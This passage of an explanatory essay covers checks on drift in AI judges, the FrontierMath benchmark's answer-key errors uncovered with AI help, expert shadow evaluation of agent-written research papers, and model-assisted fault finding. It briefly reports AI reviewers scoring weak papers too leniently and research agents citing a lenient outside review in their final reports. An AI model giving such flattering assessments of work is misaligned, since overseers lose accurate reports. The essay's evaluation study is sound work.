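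The paper's tests are "anytime-valid", which means the risk of a false alarm stays below a chosen limit however often the evaluator checks the results. Ordinary tests lack this property, so a company that runs one every month accumulates false alarms, as it would by testing many slices.

Part of the fixed set should stay hidden from whoever edits the judge's prompt. The fixed set gradually stops resembling current chats, and the fresh sample is there to catch errors that only new replies or new questions provoke. For example, people might blindly score 200 random current chats each month. If the judge's rate of disagreement with people has risen from 15% to 25% between two such samples, comparing them has roughly a 70% chance of showing a significant difference. A new product or language that accounts for few of the chats needs its own sample, for the reasons given earlier about slices.

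A rise in disagreement could also mean that the reviewers have changed. To check, the company can mix 50 old chats into the new batch without marking them. If nine labels change, eight of them from pass to fail, the reviewers have probably become stricter, since a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. This is criteria drift if the same people reviewed the chats both times. Otherwise, the new reviewers may just be stricter than the old ones.

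| Check | New human labels | Change it can detect | Change it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescore 500 stored chats | None | The judge scores the same replies differently | The judge misreads a new kind of reply |
| Score 200 fresh chats blind | 200 | The judge is less accurate on current chats | A fault in a small slice |
| Regrade 50 old chats among the new ones | 50 | Reviewers apply a different standard | A mistake that reviewers make both times |

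The first check should follow every change to the judge, and the second should come before anyone compares a new agent with the old one. All the checks rely on reviewers being able to recognise a wrong answer.

### How FrontierMath's errors came to light

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard maths problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. A model submits a short program that produces its answer, and an automated grader compares that answer with a stored one. If the stored answer is wrong, the grader marks every correct answer as wrong.

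*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem in its benchmark for correctness and ambiguity. Second reviews of a random subsample then found errors in about 1 problem in 20, a rate the paper describes as comparable to that of other major benchmarks.

Some faults surfaced when strong models disagreed with the stored answers. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that staff found issues with two problems while evaluating GPT-5.2 models. Two versions of GPT-5.2 deserved credit for both problems, and three other models deserved credit for one. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised corrected scores after a thorough human review.

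The corrected version came out on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists the changes:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (hardest) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems before the update | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% | 42% |

If the problems in the 2024 subsample had errors at the same rate, the second reviewers caught only about one in eight errors. The comparison is rough, because the benchmark has grown and the two reviews may have counted different things as errors. But it is an example of a random audit that passed because the reviewers couldn't see the errors. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist hours to solve, and the hardest take days, so a reviewer who only checks that the stored solution looks sensible can easily miss an error in the middle.

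Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and says that scores rose for every model while the rankings stayed similar. We would expect this if most errors caused the grader to reject correct answers. If all 147 did, even a perfect solver would have scored only 58% on the old version. The old FrontierMath scores therefore did not badly mislead people who were comparing models, but they understated how good the models were at maths.

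A model's help presumably made such a difference because checking a specific objection is much easier than finding one. A mathematician who reads that the fourth step drops a factor of two can go straight to that step. But models are most likely to flag stored answers that differ from their own. If a model makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the problem, the two answers will match and nothing will draw attention to the problem. Epoch AI's announcements don't specify whether people also reread the problems that no model had flagged.

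### Reviewers who have already done the work

Unlike FrontierMath problems, research papers have no right answer, and peer review, the usual way to judge them, is unreliable. The machine learning conference NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same submissions. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures imply that each committee accepted about one paper in four and that their Cohen's kappa was only about 0.33.

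To get better-prepared reviewers, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a method they call shadow evaluation in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The researchers who wrote the submissions then graded the results as if for the conference. The agents couldn't look up the findings, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

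Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, with confidence ratings of 4 and 5 out of 5. Their objections required expertise. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed a paper on detecting when data has changed, pointed out that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed. David Africa, who reviewed one on the personas of language models, thought the agent had picked its five main personality traits by hand. The engineering was sound, so a grader that checked only whether the experiments ran would not have raised these objections.

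The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the papers were unambiguously poor. Including an unlabelled human-written paper on the same question would have shown how strict the reviewers were. METR's maintainers provided that kind of baseline by also reviewing human-written code. Because both papers were bad, the study also can't show whether such reviewers would recognise a good paper from an agent. The method requires experts who have just finished the same project and can spend days on a review.

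### Reviewers with a model that points out faults

In model-assisted review, a model lists possible faults and a person decides which are real. Its value depends on how many more faults people find with it, how many false alarms they accept, and whether they overlook faults the model misses.

Kirgis and colleagues provide some evidence on how good the lists are. Their agents could get reviews from a separate copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper, and from outside AI reviewing tools. The final AI reviews raised many of the experts' criticisms, including the hand-picked traits and the leap from a few failed signals to none. But the reviews mixed the most damaging faults with many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. Such a list might help a person see where to look, but the person would still have to decide what mattered.

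The agents' internal reviews never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. Kirgis and colleagues recognise that this doesn't establish good judgment, since a program that rejected every paper unread would have the same record. The reviews were also too lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. One outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave that verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports, so the tool's leniency carried over to the agents that read its review. People might have been more sceptical than these language models were.

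On false alarms, Epoch AI says only that it believed most of its flags were valid. Going by the engineers' reviews, 13% of the flags in the audit of SWE-bench Pro were false alarms. False alarms do the least harm when a flag is easy to check. *To Err Is Human* (2025) uses a language model to look for mistakes in published AI papers, but only errors with a clear right or wrong answer, such as wrong calculations and incorrect formulas. That makes the flags verifiable, but it leaves out objections like Nguyen's and Africa's.

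Neither Epoch AI nor Kirgis and colleagues compared people who had the model's list with people who didn't. Such a comparison should count the faults on the model's list separately from those it missed, as in this invented example with 100 known faults:

| | Reviewers alone find | Reviewers with the model find |
|---|---|---|
| 70 faults that the model flags | 35 | 63 |
| 30 faults that the model misses | 15 | 9 |
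| All 100 faults | 50 | 72 |

The model raises the total number of faults found by nearly half. It also makes reviewers worse at finding the faults it misses, because they spend their time on the list and treat everything else as already checked. If those 30 faults are all of one kind, such as padded answers that the model overrates, the assisted reviewers have taken on part of its bias even though they are much better on average.

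Something like this may have happened to the pathologists who missed cancers alongside the AI. Reviewers here should be less swayed by the model than the New York crowdworkers were, because a specific claim that a reviewer can test is easier to resist than a suggested label.

To measure the effect in its own work, an organisation needs some people to review a random sample of the unflagged items without the model's help. For FrontierMath, that would mean paying mathematicians to solve some of the unflagged problems from scratch, without seeing the stored answers. Each problem would take hours or days.
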